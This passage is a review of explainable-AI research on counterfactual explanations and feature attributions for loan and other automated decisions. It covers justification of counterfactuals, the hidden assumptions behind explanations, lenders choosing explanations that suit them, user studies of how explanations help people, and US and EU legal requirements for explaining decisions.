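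Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the model's decision changing along the way. To measure the risk of unjustified counterfactuals, they sampled points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case with the other decision. They then linked neighbouring points with that decision into groups and checked which groups connected to a correctly classified training case. Across five combinations of dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unconnected group nearby.

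Searches go wrong less often than those figures suggest. The 81% comes from a dataset on reoffending, where an average of 27% of the nearby points with the other decision were unconnected. When Laugel and colleagues ran three search methods on the riskiest cases from that dataset, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals were justified. The lowest rate on any dataset was 63%.

A counterfactual can fall in a pocket of approved inputs that isn't connected to any correctly classified training case. An applicant whose details fall in such a pocket still gets the loan, but the pocket could disappear when the lender retrains the model. Laugel and colleagues consider an explanation useless or even dangerous to a doctor if it isn't based on real medical cases. Logistic regression never has such pockets. With other models, a search can return a correctly classified training case as its counterfactual, which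 is justified by definition. A mixture of two cases may not be justified, and the hybrid inputs in SHAP raise a similar problem.

### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind any explanation that singles out a few features. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. "Increase your income" could mean waiting for a raise or finding a better-paid job. If the model also uses length of employment, waiting improves both features, but a new job raises income and shortens length of employment, so the lender may refuse again.

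The second assumption is that the training data show how to compare changes in different features. A year in the same job might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Suppose an applicant could qualify at either lender with $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender would count the raise as 1.6 years and recommend waiting, while the second would count it as 0.8 years and recommend earning more. Neither calculation accounts for how hard each change is for this applicant.

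Third, such explanations treat the decision as separate from the rest of a person's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would lose that benefit by following advice to stay. If the explanation mentions only income and debt, the same person might change jobs without learning that this would hurt the application. The formal counterfactuals of Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva would help here because they list the features to keep.

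The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so a change that would work today may not work in a year. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must honour even if the model has changed. Monotonicity matters because people rarely hit a target exactly. If a model scores applicants with two to four years in their job higher than those with five or more, someone who waits too long is worse off. The number of outcomes matters because a borrower who wants only a low-interest loan learns little from advice that leads to a high-interest one. Naming the low-interest loan as the foil solves this problem, but not the other two.

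A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. Offering many options avoids the intrusion but gradually reveals the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret.

### Choosing an explanation that suits the lender

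Whoever produces the explanation decides all these questions, and may benefit from a particular answer. In the loan example, cutting debt by 0.5 and raising income by 0.5 are equally small changes. A lender that earns interest on the applicant's existing debt could always recommend raising income instead of cutting debt, and every such explanation would be true.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show how many counterfactuals a lender can choose from. On the German Credit data, with 20 features and a common type of model, they found more than 100 for each person. The lender also chooses the model, which affects which counterfactuals work. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had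 many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest of similar accuracy had none.

The explainer has at least as much freedom with attributions, since they choose the method, its settings and the background dataset. In a constructed example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to the other just by switching the background from one group to the whole population.

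They conclude that such explanations are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. An outside examiner can check the explanations only by querying the model, and could use that access to test for discrimination directly instead. This argument is strong for audits but weaker for loan applicants, who usually cannot query the model. A counterfactual gives them the answer to one query, which they can test by making the change and applying again. A lender that has to honour its counterfactuals can still choose which ones to give, but it cannot invent them. Applicants cannot test an attribution this way because there is no single correct way to divide a score among features.

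### Predicting what a model will do

Even a realistic and honest explanation is useful only if people can do something with it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers about film reviews and the Adult income data.

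In one of the two tests, students saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They then answered again after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. The model's output stayed the same in half of the cases, so always guessing "no change" would score 50%. Students averaged 63.1% without explanations.

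| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.3 | ±10.6 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction | +5.7 | ±7.9 |
| Decision Boundary: a series of edits leading to a counterfactual | +2.5 | ±11.6 |
| Prototype: the most similar learned example | +9.5 | ±8.6 |
| all four combined | +7.4 | ±9.4 |

In one test, only the Prototype method had a clear effect, and it requires a special neural network, so it cannot explain an existing model. The other test used entirely new inputs. Across both tests, LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points but had almost no effect on film reviews. The Prototype result and the LIME result on income data were the only two significant ones among 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one. The study had so few students that it could have missed moderate benefits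 from the other methods.

A sufficient condition may not help when the input changes. For example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule gave no guidance about the altered review because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

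Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. Yin and Neubig's experiment showed a similar gap between ratings and results.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared attributions and counterfactuals directly. The 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of a model and received either no explanation, SHAP scores, a counterfactual house with a predicted price €50,000 lower, or a counterfactual that gave a range for each feature instead of a single value.

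While participants could see the model's prediction and any explanation, only the group shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues call this clear superiority, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Participants then saw new houses and had to predict both the model's output and the true price. None of the explanations made a significant difference to either. The ranges therefore helped people use a prediction they could see, but did not measurably improve their understanding of how the model worked.

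### Reversing a refusal

An applicant's task is to get a better decision, which is different from predicting a model's output. In *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021) showed people recruited online three loan applications that a neural network had refused, and asked them to change each one as little as possible so that the network would approve it.

| Explanation | Successful alterations |
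|---|---|
| none | 67% |
| LIME or SHAP, as a bar chart | 65% |
| LIME or SHAP, as text | 63% |
| one counterfactual | 59% or 63% |
| three counterfactuals | 63% or 67% |

None of the explanations significantly improved the success rate. People who saw no explanation already knew that lenders prefer high incomes and good credit grades. More surprisingly, up to 41% of attempts with a single counterfactual failed, even though copying its values would have worked every time.

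Counterfactuals did help people judge how much to change. People who saw them ended up close to the decision boundary, while the others tended to change the application more than necessary. This is expected, since a counterfactual gives an amount, unlike an attribution. The groups were small, with 27 to 63 results each, so a moderate difference in success could easily have gone undetected.

### Judging cases and learning from explanations

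Fraud analysts want explanations for a different reason, to help them decide whether to trust a model's warning. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional analysts. Two versions used the kind of chosen reference discussed earlier, one with counterfactuals generated by DiCE and the other with background cases selected by their model scores. The table shows five of the eight versions. An odds ratio above 1 means that a good result was more likely than with no explanation (for accuracy and confidence) or than with the average explanation (for clarity).

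| Background | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| other cases, as in KernelSHAP | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| each missing feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| similar cases (conditional averages) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| generated counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| cases with selected model scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version made decisions significantly more accurate, but conditional averages and generated counterfactuals made people considerably more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage analysts to rely on a model when they shouldn't. They also found that standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict what people found clear. People were less confident when attributions were concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume such attributions are easier to understand.

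*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether contrastive explanations help people learn. The experiment had 628 people recommend exercises. A separate model predicted what an average person would choose, and the explanation compared the AI's recommendation with this predicted choice. People who received these explanations improved their own skills significantly more than people who saw only the reasons for the recommendation, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

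A predicted human choice seems to have worked better as the foil than a random one, though the difference was only marginally significant. The result supports Miller's view that a good explanation addresses what the listener expected. It is not direct evidence for subtracting attributions, because the participants were learning about exercise and a language model had added general knowledge to the explanations.

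### Which changes people prefer

Most searches are based on the assumption that people want the smallest change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this by asking 20 people to compare pairs of changes that would reverse a loan refusal. In each pair, one option was closer to the original application, and the other was easier according to weights the researchers had set. People chose the closer option 64% of the time, so distance predicted their preferences better than chance but far from perfectly, while the researchers' weights did worse than chance. For example, one participant preferred moving from a private-sector job to a government job over asking for a smaller loan.

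The remedy is to learn each person's weights. In a second study, 41 people made repeated choices between pairs of changes, from which Choudhury and colleagues estimated a weight wᵢ for how hard each feature was for that person to change. The cost of a counterfactual x′ is then

cost = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / range of feature i

They also found that people reject any option that changes a feature by more than they consider acceptable, however easy the other changes are. A model that first removes such options and then picks the one that is easiest for the person predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. The participants were imagining a loan application, so they may act differently after a real refusal.

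According to a review in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than feature scores, especially after an unfavourable decision, but a counterfactual that doesn't fit their needs can be worse than a list of scores. In one study it cites, letting people rule out changes or set limits helped them more than letting them rank features by priority. To offer useful recourse, a lender should therefore ask applicants what they cannot or will not change before searching for counterfactuals.

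### Legal requirements

Under Regulation B, as Barocas and colleagues describe it, a US lender that refuses credit must disclose the actual principal reasons, in practice no more than four, but doesn't have to tell the applicant what to change. It also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. A ranked attribution fits this requirement well, but a counterfactual alone may not, because the regulation forbids omitting a principal reason and a counterfactual can omit one that is hard to change.

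The official commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. For a linear score, these shortfalls are negative SHAP values computed against two different background datasets, and the two methods can give different reasons. The earlier loan applicant, for example, fell short only on debt compared with the average applicant, but fell slightly further short on income than on debt compared with two approved applicants.

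European law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues noted in 2022 that the EU Court of Justice still had to settle what this means. The Court ruled on it in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

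The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It added that a national court might find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result. Unlike a list of SHAP values, a counterfactual gives this information for at least one variation. But the Court did not require counterfactuals, and one may not be enough to convey the principles behind a decision.

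Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, unless EU law already gives them one. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission later proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems. A contrastive attribution can help identify the main elements of a decision, and a counterfactual can show that one of them was decisive. Neither can describe the system's role, such as whether a member of staff reviewed the score before refusing the loan.
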